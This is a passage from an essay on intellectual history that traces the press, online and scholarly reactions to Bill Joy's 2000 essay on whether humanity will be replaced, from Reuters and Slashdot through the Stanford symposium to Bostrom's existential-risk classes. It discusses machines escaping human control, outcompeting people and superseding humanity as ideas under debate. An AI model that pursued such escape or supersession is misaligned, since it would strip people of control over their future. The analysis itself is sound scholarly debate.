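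Reuters had the most dramatic version. Its report opened with a nightmare world in which "supersmart machines force mankind into extinction". This phrase combines replacement with killing and makes the machines responsible for both. Someone who read only that sentence would probably have imagined a war, not Moravec's robots outbidding people for land. The Globe and Mail's *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000), a shortened version printed in Canada on 14 March, left out Kaczynski.

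Reuters also asked executives at PC Forum, an industry conference in Arizona, for their views. Michael Campbell of the software company SAP America said the world was changing dramatically for the better. Steve Kirsch, founder of the search company Infoseek, thought some research was moving too slowly. He gave the example of embryonic stem cell research, blaming government restrictions and saying that "lives are going to be lost". If Joy was concerned about deaths, this was a fair reply, because delaying a cure also kills people. It would not have answered a concern about humans being replaced, which none of the executives mentioned. Steve Larsen of Net Perceptions, which made website personalisation software, agreed with Joy that technologists failed to study the long-range implications of their work.

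By the end of the week, the British technology site The Register had published a longer and more sceptical summary, *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000). It described destructive self-replication as his main concern, but added that he particularly feared robots escaping human control. Its writer doubted that a robotic world was possible in our lifetimes, if at all, and wondered whether somebody would one day prove that no machine can be more intelligent than its inventor. That idea was already false in at least one narrow field, since IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, which none of its builders could have done.

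### What readers made of it online

Perhaps the most useful question about the essay was whether Joy wanted humans only to survive or also to stay as they were. It was raised on 13 March by a member of the Extropians, a mailing list for transhumanists, who had not read the essay and was replying to another member's description of it. The description left the answer unclear, and the full essay does not settle it either. The writer distinguished the end of people like those who have lived so far from the end of any intelligence that resembles them. Extropians, the writer said, would not support gray goo or a biotechnological accident that killed everyone, but they accepted that humanity might become entirely nonbiological. The writer expected many people to think this no better than being wiped out, and said that such people needed a better reason than "mindless genetic programming".

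Two days later, Fehlinger complained on the same list that Joy was no Einstein and had no business comparing his essay to Einstein's letter. Fehlinger had read the reports in the Times and the Post but not yet the essay.

Tom Atlee, who promoted new forms of citizen participation, reprinted Garreau's report on 19 March. *Are we awake yet?* (Atlee, 2000) also raises the fear of human extinction within decades, but Atlee was mostly interested in who should decide. He thought regulation could not keep up with such complex systems and wanted panels of ordinary citizens to study new technologies and advise on them. Such panels would have addressed Joy's complaint that nobody was in control, but he would presumably have been disappointed if a panel had welcomed the replacement of humans.

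On Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, people posted 408 comments under a link to Joy's essay. Some argued about vi, the text editor he had written at Berkeley. One system administrator found vi needlessly difficult and said it should have been extinct by now. Another reader was sure that engineers would build in safeguards because people are too arrogant to let their creations believe themselves superior.

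One commenter separated four dangers more clearly than any of the newspapers had: people might become wholly dependent on machines, robots might crowd them out, people might lose something essential as they modified themselves, or a biological or mechanical plague might destroy the earth. The commenter thought only the plague had to be avoided.

The commenter hoped that some people would refuse to depend on machines, and thought the rest would soon notice if dependence turned out badly. This underrates the pressure to go along, which Kaczynski had described in his example of the car. On being crowded out, the commenter pointed out that people hardly compete with giant squid, because the two live in different places. Robots might likewise mine asteroids and collect sunlight in space, and leave the earth to us. But living apart protects the squid only as long as nobody wants what is in the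 deep sea. And though robots could eventually move to space, the first ones would come out of factories on land, next to the mines, power stations and roads that people also use.

The commenter's answer on losing our humanity was more radical. As long as some sentient beings went on trying to understand the universe, the commenter thought "it matters little" what form they took, and they did not even have to be our descendants. Moravec would have agreed with most of this view, and Joy most needed to argue against it if he thought replacement was bad in itself. The commenter put the difference down to having a more optimistic temperament than Joy and being more willing to accept changes to humanity.

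Another Slashdot reader objected to Kaczynski's claim that life without necessary work would be purposeless. Without business meetings and programming deadlines, the reader argued, people would finally have time for the arts, the mind and the stars. "Let the bot fix my transmission", the reader wrote, preferring to play music. The reader welcomed Moravec's idea of a comfortable retirement.

### Silicon Valley and the letters to Wired

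On 5 April, Wired News published a report by Lakshmi Chaudhry headlined "Valley to Bill Joy: 'Zzzzzzz'", which conveys boredom and mentions no harm. Hillis had told Markoff much the same about his colleagues, saying that very few technologists look at the whole picture and that most who do are optimists. Five days after the Wired News report, Salon published "Killjoy", whose summary described a frightening future of self-replicating machines. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, includes both articles in its reading list.

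Indifference was worse for Joy than disagreement, because his proposal depended on scientists and engineers choosing to give up certain work, and opponents who argued with him at least had to consider the proposal. The timing was also bad. Technology shares peaked on the Friday before Garreau's report and were falling sharply by early April, so many executives may have been thinking more about their companies' survival than about humanity's.

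Wired's readers were more interested. The July issue had about ten pages of responses from 85 people, according to *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a post to the Extropians list. Its writer had hoped the responses would attack Joy and was disappointed that most were favourable, so this account is probably reliable. The responses don't show that most readers agreed with Joy, because the editors chose which letters to print and had an interest in making their cover story look important.

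Two of the letters quoted in the post mainly praise Joy for speaking up. The novelist Bruce Sterling welcomed Joy's moral crisis, joking that one should always have the crisis first. The publisher Tim O'Reilly wished that political leaders would be as moved by Joy's words as Edmund Burke was by a speech the painter Joshua Reynolds gave.

Kurzweil wrote that he and Joy disagreed only about the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how broad a field people should give up. He argued that if governments banned whole areas of technology, the work would go underground and the least responsible people would end up with all the expertise. He thought that giving up narrower kinds of work would buy time to develop defences. This makes sense for viruses, since researchers could refuse to build a particularly dangerous strain and still make vaccines. It would be hard to apply to the replacement of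 humans by machines, since Kurzweil did not regard merging with machines as one of the dangers.

The novelist Vernor Vinge liked the idea of granularity and added that a ban is probably bad if enforcing it requires someone to keep the banned technology. A police force that used intelligent robots to enforce a ban on them, for instance, would have to be exempt from it. He joked, with a smiley, that he hoped the debate would continue "into post-human forums". He was the only one of the four to mention what might come after humans.

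In *Letters to the Editor*, a letter he reprinted on his website, Jim Davies disputed Joy's claim that computing power would make smart robots possible by 2030. He wrote that much of the most advanced research in artificial intelligence did not even strain existing computers, and that a poor understanding of intelligence was holding it back.

### A year of invitations

In July 2000, Karin (2000), who directed a national partnership of supercomputing centres, wrote that the essay was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had repeated his concerns at several forums sponsored by the Aspen Institute. In August, Joy (2000) told readers of the French newspaper Libération that he had recently spoken at a conference on future technologies sponsored by the US Defense Department. By October, Dixon counted at least one talk or article by Joy every week. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had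 asked him to open a public lecture series with a talk on science and safety.

One of the best-reported events took place on 14 February 2001 at Grace Cathedral in San Francisco, before an audience of 200. In *Guiding Science*, his report for the San Jose Mercury News, Scheinin (2001) wrote that Joy warned of pathogens that could decimate whole societies, and of robots that would merge with people and then conceivably "subjugate and even replace" them. But the examples Joy had collected since writing the essay were all about disease. Russian scientists had reportedly made an anthrax that resisted vaccines, and Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for mice had accidentally created a disease that killed the mice.

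Joy also said he could imagine society doing without a gene therapy that might save a child from incurable cancer, if the research was dangerous enough to everyone else. Ken Culver, a geneticist at the drug company Novartis, asked whether people really wanted to give up their understanding of the human genome because of a speculative theory about sinister behaviour. Manuela Veloso, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon, told Joy, "You shut Sun and I will close my laboratory", because her work depended on fast computers like those made by Sun, his company.

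The example of the child makes sense only if her death would prevent a very great harm. Many people would accept one death to prevent a plague that might kill millions, but far fewer would let a child die to keep her great-grandchildren from choosing to live as software. Joy may have objected to that future too, but he was evidently asking his audience to make the sacrifice to prevent the plague.

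| Account | People killed | People replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Garreau | Yes, by self-replicating plagues | Only if "something like extinction" includes it |
| Markoff | Yes, by diseases or replicators | One sentence on competition for resources |
| Reuters | Yes | Yes, by force |
| The Register | Yes, by self-replication | Only as robots escaping control |
| Slashdot commenter | Yes, and the only outcome to avoid | Yes, but acceptable |
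| Wired News headline | No | No |
| Four letters in Wired | Implied by talk of terrorists | Only in Vinge's joke |
| Scheinin | Yes, by pathogens | Yes, by robots |

Joy had written mostly about killing, so the reporters did not badly misrepresent him by doing the same. But they left out how he reached that subject, and the essay's title is hard to understand without Kaczynski's superfluous workers and Moravec's robot companies. Kilty (2000), in *Bill Joy's Fears*, said the title had intrigued him so much that he read the essay to find out who "us" was. He was disappointed, but the first premise he discussed was the drift into dependence on machines, which Garreau had not mentioned.

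All this shows that Joy had people's attention, partly thanks to Wired. In *Joy, to the World*, a hostile column, Postrel wrote that the magazine had always had a genius for publicity and that its "hype machine" had come roaring back with Joy's article. But neither Dixon, after seven months, nor Scheinin, after eleven, mentions any practical influence, such as a laboratory dropping a project or a professional society adopting the oath for scientists that Joy wanted. In November 2000 the media magazine Brill's Content put Joy on its Influence List, but the reason Kilty gives is the article's brilliance, not any change it had caused.

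Before the Grace Cathedral forum, Joy told Scheinin about a rabbi who had suggested declaring nanotechnology not kosher and having the Pope call it a mortal sin. Joy had answered that most people in his company did not think like that. In a talk that April, a year after the essay, he said the technology industry had barely responded.

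## Replies to the claim that machines would replace people

On 1 April 2000, less than three weeks after Joy's essay went on sale, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford University called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Joy sat on the panel with Moravec, Kurzweil and five others. One visitor put the audience at 700 to 800, and Salon's *Killjoy* (2000) put it at about 1,000.

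Joy's critics in the first few years after his essay disagreed with him about different things. Some doubted that machines would replace people, and some saw little wrong with that prospect. Others argued only that giving up research would not work, and they were mostly thinking of plagues and gray goo rather than the replacement of people.

### The Stanford symposium

In a report for the Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), the visitor wrote that Hofstadter admitted stacking the panel with people who thought systems other than brains might have something like a mind. Nobody on stage was there to defend Searle's view, so the speakers could go straight to discussing what such machines would mean for people.

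Hofstadter described two routes to disaster, according to Craig Kaplan's notes in the Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000). On the "High IQ" route, intelligent machines take over the earth and perhaps eliminate humanity. On the "Low IQ" route, mindless nanomachines turn everything into gray goo. Neither route includes a world in which people survive but are no longer needed.

Joy repeated his three dangers and his call for relinquishment. Kaplan reports that Joy spoke of superintelligent robots that could destroy us, which is Hofstadter's first route. The visitor thought Joy worried most that machines had no values to guide what they did. Near the end, Joy quietly told everyone in the room that they did not realise where the qualities they were discussing came from. The visitor took these qualities to include sentience and motivation. Joy may have been about to say what a robot successor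 would lack, which his essay never explains, but the session was nearly over.

Kurzweil predicted that by 2050 a $1,000 computer would match all human brains combined. He also mocked Joy with an invented press release in which Joy gave up all work on hardware and software because it might harm the world. Half an hour later, he conceded that developing everything at full speed was probably naive.

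In a talk transcribed on organism.earth, Moravec discussed Joy's warning and said people were apprehensive largely because they feared change. They knew how to live as they were but did not know what they would become. He compared the new technologies to dynamite, which anyone can learn to make. People occasionally set off bombs, but societies have developed ways to cope, much as organisms developed immune systems after the first pathogens appeared. He expected societies to cope with an engineered disease too. It might do considerable damage, but then a thousand times as many people as had made it would work on a cure.

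Moravec also thought people could escape biological dangers by moving their minds into machines. This defence against Joy's plague would bring about the very replacement that the symposium was about. People who feared only death could gladly accept it if uploading worked, but those who also feared the end of biological humanity would be accepting a certain loss to avoid a possible one.

Salon reported that Moravec wanted people to be proud of their technological successors even if they wiped out humanity. He says nothing so stark in the transcript, though he may have gone further in the discussion. He spent most of his talk on vacuum cleaners, and hoped to see a machine before 2010 that could map a house and clean it unattended. He put the computers available for robots at the time of his talk at about the level of a guppy, and recalled a Stanford robot that took five hours to cross thirty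 metres of cluttered room in 1979.

### Doubts that machines would get that far

Another panellist, John Koza, who invented a way to breed computer programs by something like natural selection, estimated the gap between computers and the human brain. He counted about 10¹² connections in the brain, each working about a thousand times a second, or 10¹⁵ operations a second. A computer like Moravec's, at a billion instructions a second, would need about twelve days to do what the brain does in one second. If computers kept doubling in speed every eighteen months, they would close this millionfold gap in thirty years, which is the forecast Joy relied on.

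John Holland, a pioneer of the same field, thought this was the wrong gap to measure. He said that software was improving much more slowly than hardware, and that a lizard faces far more complicated problems than a chess or Go player. A computer a million times as fast does not help if nobody knows how to write the program.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, made more of this point that September. His *One Half a Manifesto* mainly criticized what he called "cybernetic totalism", a set of beliefs that he thought could transform human experience more powerfully than any earlier ideology or religion. But he told MetroActive in an interview that neither Joy's nanobots nor Moravec's mind children were possible, because code could not keep up with processing power. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jaron Lanier*, he joked that buggy software made a "Planet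 of Help Desks" more likely than machine supremacy.

Joy and Lanier both drew on their experience of bad software, but Joy concluded that the robots would be dangerous and Lanier that nobody would manage to build them. Each could be right about a different kind of machine. A robot surgeon with a thousand faults might never leave the laboratory, but a self-copying machine with as many faults would still be dangerous if it could keep copying itself. Joy made much the same distinction in his interview with Salon, where he said that attackers need overwhelming force and only defenders need reliability. Lanier's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that machines would replace people than against the danger of gray goo.

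Lanier also doubted that uploading or long life would become cheap enough to change the whole species. In his essay on Edge, he argued that bad software would keep near-immortality expensive even if everything else got cheaper, so only a few people could afford it. He added that if immortality did become cheap, so would the biological weapons Joy feared. On this view, most people would stay biological, but they might have to share the world with a small class of rich people who did not die. That prospect is not reassuring, because such a class would resemble Kaczynski's elite.

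The argument about software has weakened over time. Engineers no longer have to write every rule, because they can train a program on enormous numbers of examples. By the 2020s such programs could hold a conversation, write code and beat any human at Go, though their makers often could not explain how. Lanier and Holland were right that faster chips would not be enough, but researchers found the missing methods within about two decades. Lanier also expected the results to be unreliable, and that prediction has held up better.

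Kurzweil had a standard answer to people who thought the dangers were remote. In Partisan Review (2002), he recalled a Nobel laureate in biology who said that runaway nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that it would take a hundred years at the current rate of progress, but he thought the rate doubled every ten years, which would shorten the time to about thirty years. The arithmetic is right, but the biologist had no particular reason to accept the doubling, since there is no agreed way to measure progress in general.

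### Doubts that machines would take people's place

Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, expected there to be millions of kinds of machine minds, clever in different ways from human ones. In *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, the text of his symposium answer on The Technium, he pointed out that replacement is rare in nature. A new species usually fits in among existing ones because creating a niche is easier than taking over an occupied one, and most extinctions have other causes, such as comets and changes in climate. He said that a calculator is already better at arithmetic than anyone, but nobody feels threatened by it because it is a different kind of mind.

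Kelly's argument uses biology better than Moravec's marsupial example does, and it may well be true of the first intelligent machines. But more than 99 percent of the species that have ever lived are extinct, and one species can wipe out another without wanting its niche. Farmers who drain a marsh kill the frogs because they want the land, not because they want to live as frogs do. Kelly shows that robots need not want our way of life, but Moravec's robots could displace us just by wanting our land.

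Kelly was also one of the few who asked what people would do all day. He thought we would build robots mainly for the work we don't want, so that people could say for the first time that they would do "Anything we want to do". He therefore rejected Kaczynski's premise that machines do everything better. But he was forecasting what companies will sell, and a company will sell a machine that writes songs if people buy it, however much songwriters enjoy their work. A songwriter could still write for pleasure. Kaczynski and the hobbyists disagree about whether that would be enough for her, and Kelly assumes it would.

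John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, who studied education and society at Berkeley, gave a broader reason for doubt in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, published on 13 April (Brown and Duguid, 2000). They thought Joy had tunnel vision because he followed the technology and left out the people who would react to it. Futurists in the 1950s had promised a small nuclear power plant in every home. They did not foresee that protesters, regulators, treaties and the neighbours of Three Mile Island would drastically slow nuclear power. Genetically modified food also looked unstoppable until about 1999, when consumers boycotted it and Monsanto suspended research on sterile seeds.

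Joy had written that there were no brakes, but these cases show that a technology can be feasible, profitable and well funded and still not spread. Brown and Duguid also wrote that Joy, like many futurists, counted "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", skipping the steps in between. The step from molecules that copy themselves in a test tube to a species of robots is very large, and people would have many chances to object along the way.

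People objected to nuclear reactors and genetically modified maize because they were afraid of them. They may not be afraid of a machine that reads X-rays well, and fewer still will protest against cheaper taxis. Brown and Duguid list "market institutions" among the social forces that restrain technology, but including social forces in a forecast does not always make it milder. In Moravec's story, the market prices people out of existence, and in Kaczynski's example of the car, it leaves walkers with no choice.

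Brown and Duguid argued that robots' programs were good at what people do badly and bad at judgement, discretion and tacit understanding, so they were "complementary systems, not rivals to humanity". That was accurate in 2000, but complementary systems can become replacements. The switchboard complemented the telephone operator until engineers built an exchange that made the connections itself. Brown and Duguid also said that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning and language of a five-year-old, a fair judgement then but plainly out of date now.

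Brown and Duguid thought artificial life would be no threat to society until it could, among other things, enter a debate, take a class, join a union or pass a law. Programs can now do the first two passably. No program can pass a law, because people have not given machines that power, and Moravec's plan for a pensioned humanity depended on people never giving it to them. Brown and Duguid were therefore right to look at institutions, but the protection comes from rules about who can vote and own things rather than from robots' lack of social skill.

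They ended by suggesting that warnings like Joy's can help prevent what they predict. Malthus had said that population would outgrow the food supply, and they thought his warning helped prevent famine. Better farming, and later smaller families, probably did far more to prevent it.

Joy did not deny that society could respond, but he doubted that it would do so quickly enough. In *An Interview with Bill Joy* (*Wild Duck Review*, 2000), Walker quotes him as saying that technology was evolving about a thousand times faster than culture. He cannot have measured this, but his worry is reasonable, since it took decades of argument and several accidents to rein in nuclear power.

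### Whether being replaced would be a loss

In the Salon interview of 10 April, the interviewer asked Joy about Moravec's view that we should be honoured to bring about a higher form of evolution, even if it killed us off. "Nah," said Joy. He argued that evolution had more or less stopped with human beings, because people now change through culture rather than genes, and that a society decides what it wants. Business might run more efficiently if the poor starved in the streets, he argued, but most Western countries have chosen to pay for a safety net. He thought Moravec wanted to bring Darwinism back as a side effect of capitalism, "without anybody asking for it".

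This is Joy's most direct reply to the idea that our successors would deserve to replace us. He exaggerated about evolution, which has not stopped. In the last ten thousand years, for example, many populations have evolved the ability to digest milk as adults. But his main point was right, because the fact that something would win a competition is no reason to hold it, and people have often refused to.

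This was an odd point to make against Moravec, who, like Joy, wanted a safety net and had proposed taxing the robot companies to pay for one. The two men disagreed about what should come after it. Joy complained that nobody had asked for successors and called the whole idea "an awful crazy thing", but he did not say what would be crazy about it if everyone had agreed to it.

Joy made a better argument in his interview with Walker than any in the essay. He said it was arrogant to think we could design a world after biology, and fanciful to think that an improved human made of silicon would be anything like us. If we made such beings and left them to evolve, the result "won't be human for long". Suppose a million people upload their minds, and each can make altered copies of herself. One copy drops her love of painting and uses the time to earn money, which pays for more copies. Another keeps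 painting and makes fewer copies. After enough rounds, most of the population descends from those who dropped painting, although nobody decided that it should go. The fondness for Cézanne that Joy had called part of our humanity could disappear even if every upload was perfect.

The argument counts against both Kurzweil and Moravec, but it depends on evolution continuing unchecked. Strictly limiting copying could avoid the problem, but Joy does not consider this. He allows that we might lengthen our lives substantially "in our bodies as we know them", so he objects to a new kind of being rather than to long life itself.

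Max More, the philosopher who had founded the extropian movement's magazine, *Extropy*, replied to Joy in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called Joy's comments about losing our humanity "frustratingly offhand" and promised to deal with them in a separate response. He compared Joy's wish to protect humanity's dominance by blocking anything smarter to an old-fashioned company's attempt to suppress a rival's invention. More preferred Cisco and Microsoft's strategy of "embrace and extend". He argued that if people absorbed each advance as it came, through implants and through their organisations, there would never be a separate race of machines to supersede them.

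This proposal turns Kurzweil's merging of humans and machines into a policy, and it answers the fear of an "us-versus-them situation" quite well. But the comparison with Microsoft is unfortunate, because the company's competitors complained that it adopted other people's standards, extended them and so drove out the originals. By analogy, if the machine part of a mind kept growing while the brain stayed the same, the brain would be driven out.

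More also argued that the human race is already going extinct, one person at a time. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that people excuse because they are used to it, and he thought that delaying the technologies Joy feared would prolong it. The argument is a serious one, since more than 50 million people died in 2000. But when an old woman dies, her grandchildren, her language and the hospital she helped to build normally go on without her, which they would not do in an extinction. Anyone who cares about those things has a reason to fear extinction beyond the number of deaths. Moravec would have to agree, since he cared about little else.

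More did not consider survival the highest value. He quoted Nietzsche's Zarathustra, who asks how man shall be overcome, while cautious people ask how man may be preserved. More expected humanity to turn into something better, so he welcomed the replacement of humans as long as they themselves became the successors. He did not discuss people who are not needed for work or decisions in this essay.

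Toth-Fejel valued people for what they are rather than what they do, so he thought a machine that took a person's job could not lower that person's worth. He supported this with a newspaper column in which a psychologist's successful client asked whether there was more to life. The psychologist told her client to find a hobby, which appalled Toth-Fejel because he believed that God gives each person a purpose that no hobby can replace.

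Although Toth-Fejel called Kaczynski an idiot, he agreed with him that people need something more serious than hobbies. For Kaczynski this was the effort to stay alive, which machines could make unnecessary, while for Toth-Fejel it was truth and love, which they could not. His answer to the fear of being superfluous is the most complete one, at least for readers who share his faith. Others can still accept that usefulness and worth are different things, since a baby has worth but is no use to anybody. This distinction does not solve the practical problem, because a person of infinite worth can still be unable to pay rent or overrule a machine.

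### Whether relinquishment would help

Moravec told the symposium that the chance of stopping the new technologies was "essentially zero". He said they required no special materials, and any company that improved its processes slightly would grow at the expense of the others. He recalled a slogan from the 1980s, when American manufacturers were losing to Japanese ones: "Either automate, emigrate, or evaporate." This reason to doubt relinquishment applies to obsolescence as much as to plague, perhaps more, because factory owners have a daily incentive to replace workers, while hardly anyone has an incentive to start a plague.

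According to Kaplan's notes at the Ceptual Institute, Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist on the same panel, gave three reasons against relinquishment: people who do no research do not know what they are talking about, bad actors will get the technology anyway, and the technology can save lives. He also suggested asking whether a given technology mainly helps attackers, as nuclear weapons do, or defenders, as castles did. Joy asked him which side nanotechnology helps, and the visitor thought Merkle dodged the question. Holland took a middle position. He wanted bodies to discuss and regulate the dangers, and thought it most important to avoid mistakes nobody could recover from.

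More turned Merkle's second reason into an argument about odds. He put the chance that six billion people would all give up such useful technologies at "practically" zero, and he thought that a partial ban would disarm only the responsible. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of disaster is 30 percent if nobody tries relinquishment, and that an attempt would cut the risk to zero if it succeeded but raise it to 35 percent if it failed. The attempt would then lower the overall risk only if its chance of success were above about 14 percent. More's estimate is well below that, and Joy gave none.

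Refusing to replace people with machines is less dangerous for a country than giving up virus research while its enemy continues, because without the research it may die of the enemy's virus. If it refuses to automate while its neighbours go ahead, it becomes poorer than they are, but it still has its people and can automate later. Refusing to automate is therefore not "disarmament" unless the neighbours' machines also run their armies.

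Postrel summarised the first part of Joy's essay more fully than most critics did, listing people's dependence on machines, robots that outbid us for resources, and our gradual merging with machines. But she got Kaczynski's story wrong when she wrote that in it we "essentially bore ourselves to death". His point was that people could no longer safely switch the machines off. She then set the subject aside in a parenthesis, "let's leave aside the killer robots", and argued about weapons.

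Her argument about weapons was strong. If almost anybody could make a plague, she argued, a ban would require inspectors in every garage, basement and bathroom on earth, and the authorities of 2000 could not find one suspected bomber hiding in the hills of North Carolina. Since nobody can foresee every hazard, she wanted as many ways as possible to recover from one. She noted that the United States had given up biological weapons but had kept its disease control centres and continued to vaccinate soldiers.

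None of this applies easily to replacement, because companies would replace people openly and no defense comparable to a vaccine can keep people from becoming unnecessary. Postrel's most general objection is that billions of people with their own purposes will never agree on where the species is headed. She does not mention that, if people cannot agree to stop, they could also be replaced without agreeing to it, through the combined effect of other people's purchases. She would presumably prefer that to a master plan, but Joy found it frightening. Their main disagreement is over whether unplanned change is acceptable.

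The physicist Freeman Dyson replied to Joy in a 2003 review of *Prey*, Michael Crichton's thriller about a company whose tiny robots work together. The review's title, "The Future Needs Us!", contradicts Joy's, but its best-known part is about physics. *Dyson On Grey Goo, Bioterrorism, and Censorship*, a Slashdot summary by Phronesis, reports his calculation that robots the size of red blood cells would get at most 20 nanowatts from the sun and could move at no more than 2 millimetres a second, which is about 1/700 of a person's walking speed.

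That argument rules out Crichton's swarm but not gray goo, because Joy expected the goo to blow about like pollen, and single-celled algae live and multiply on about as much sunlight. The Kurzweil Library's *The Future Needs Us!* (2003) describes the review as a libertarian response to Joy's advice to relinquish research, which puts Dyson on the same side as Postrel.

| Critic | What the critic denied | Joy's fear that the reply addresses |
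|---|---|---|
| Holland | That faster computers would soon match people | Supersession |
| Lanier | That software would be good enough | Supersession and destruction |
| Kelly | That machines would want our place | Supersession and obsolescence |
| Brown and Duguid | That society would fail to respond | Destruction, and briefly the other two |
| Moravec, at Stanford | That anyone could stop it, or should fear it | Supersession and destruction |
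| More | That merging is a loss, and that a ban would work | Supersession and destruction |
| Toth-Fejel | That people must be useful to matter | Mainly obsolescence |
| Merkle | That a ban would work | Destruction |
| Postrel | That a ban would work | Destruction |
| Dyson | That tiny robots could hunt people, and that research should stop | Destruction |

### What Joy said in return

Joy told Salon that his fondest wish was for someone to show that he was totally wrong. He said that nobody had, and that there was not much dispute about his analysis of the problem. But Holland had disputed it nine days earlier while sharing a stage with Joy. Joy seems to have been referring to the danger of misuse, which even Moravec acknowledged.

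In the same interview, Joy readily took a question about machines as one about weapons. Asked whether his own work might help create the superintelligent machines he feared, he answered that he was now trying to make computers more reliable. He said this did not contribute to the problem because "the problem I'm concerned about is offensive uses of these things". As in his essay, he did not consider that reliable software would also help anyone building a replacement for people.

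Joy replied to those who trusted in defences that an attacker needs to succeed only once. He told Walker that a defence against all possible viruses would have to work like a perfect immune system, able to deal with unknown threats as well as known ones, and he thought that impossible. This is a strong reply to Moravec, whose immune systems improve after each attack, because a population can learn from a plague only if some of its members survive.

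Joy was less consistent about who would cause the harm. He told Salon that he was not worried about commercial companies, only about "crazy people". He told Walker nearly the opposite, that James Bond-style megalomaniacs concerned him less than a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody foresaw. The second answer is more compatible with the replacement claim, since machines could replace people without anyone intending harm. As Joy noticed, it also makes the problem harder to remedy, because the police cannot easily deal with people who are doing nothing wrong.

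By February 2001, when he spoke at Grace Cathedral, Joy was proposing several smaller measures. Scheinin reported that he wanted an oath for scientists, a requirement that companies enter the risk of catastrophe in their accounts, and limits on free speech to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. When critics called him an enemy of the open society, Joy asked what good society was "if we can't protect it from these kooks". Limits on speech would not slow the replacement of people by machines. Making companies account for risk might, if regulators counted a lost livelihood or skill as a cost, though Joy was talking about catastrophes.

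Philip Clayton, a philosopher on the cathedral panel, asked whether people vote for the good of the seventh generation or for their own. This question fits the problem of replacement better than anything in Joy's proposals, because the people who buy helpful machines benefit from them, while the people who would grow up with nothing to do are not yet born.

Joy meant to answer his critics in a book. In Wired's *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), he said he had written two manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought people no longer needed. In the second he described what to do, but he was holding it back because he was not satisfied with his prescriptions.

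## Whether replacement counted as a catastrophe after 2000

While Joy was holding back his second manuscript, philosophers and scientists were listing the ways humanity could lose its future. They had to decide what belonged on their lists, so they could not leave replacement as vague as Joy had. They agreed that a plague that kills everyone belonged, but disagreed about a world in which machines have replaced people and are doing well.

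Leslie, whose book *The End of the World* (1996) gave Joy his figure of 30 percent, considered the replacement of humans by computers a threat. In an article that year, he wrote that at least one expert had announced he was working towards it, and that the computers "might soon be working towards it themselves". Leslie doubted that computers could be conscious, and if someone had persuaded him that they could, he would have needed another reason to call their success a disaster.

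Leslie also thought that some arguments were dangerous. In 1999 he listed the philosophers "who see no duty to keep the human race in existence" alongside nuclear war and new diseases. Some of them reasoned that people who never exist cannot have a right to be born, so letting humanity end would not wrong them. Leslie had joked earlier that such doctrines would threaten our survival only if anyone listened to philosophers.

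### Bostrom's four kinds of disaster

The catalogue of dangers that most shaped later discussion was *Existential Risks* (2002), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom cited Joy's essay and thanked Joy for discussions. Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. He classed the theft of a car as personal and endurable, and a genocide as local and terminal. An **existential risk** is global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome would either annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

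This definition does not mention human beings. A robot built in Pittsburgh is intelligent and comes from Earth, so a future full of such robots might satisfy it as well as a future full of people. Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, with two names borrowed from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

- A **bang** is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life.
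- In a **crunch**, human life continues, but something permanently stops it from developing into "posthumanity", a society of beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours.
- A **shriek** is a posthuman future that contains only a very small part of what was possible and desirable.
- In a **whimper**, a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value.

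Bostrom mentioned Joy's essay in a footnote to his discussion of "bangs," his term for sudden extinction disasters. The plague and the gray goo fit reasonably well there, but the Kaczynski and Moravec scenarios that Joy started from belong in other categories. Bostrom thought a conventional war between humans and robots of roughly human ability was extremely unlikely, and he suspected that people overrate dangers that make good films.

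### Where Joy's outcomes would fall

A virus that killed everyone would be a "bang" in Bostrom's terms, but one that killed most people would not be an existential disaster if the survivors rebuilt. Bostrom wrote that even the world wars and the Black Death were "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. He ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely bang, an engineered disease fifth and an accident with gray goo sixth. He placed the accident lower because careful engineers could make replicators depend on a rare chemical that does not occur in nature.

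*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for setting the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high". The criticism is fair if people use the term to decide which dangers deserve attention. It is weaker as an objection to the definition, since a hospital can keep a separate list of fatal diseases without thinking the others trivial. Bostrom says that a disaster can be endurable and still extremely horrible.

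Moravec's robots, which outbid people for land and energy, are harder to classify. In an appendix, Bostrom describes an "evolutionary whimper" that has much in common with Moravec's economics. In it, machines and uploaded people who spent some of their resources on "hobbies", meaning anything unproductive, would fall behind those who did not, as in the example of the uploaded people who kept painting.

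Suppose two groups of machines start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows 2 percent richer each year, while the other spends some of its income on music and grows 1 percent richer. After 500 years the second group is about 145 times as rich as it was at the start, but it owns less than 1 percent of the two groups' combined wealth. Bostrom was unsure whether this would count as a whimper, and thought it depended on how much potential had been lost. If nobody enforced property rights, the second group would probably lose its wealth and die out.

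Bostrom proposed taxing those without hobbies, much as Moravec had wanted to tax the robot companies. But he recognized that a society that taxed its most productive members would lose to one that did not. He therefore thought the world might need a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. A singleton would give humanity the common plan that Joy wished for and that Postrel thought billions of people could never agree on.

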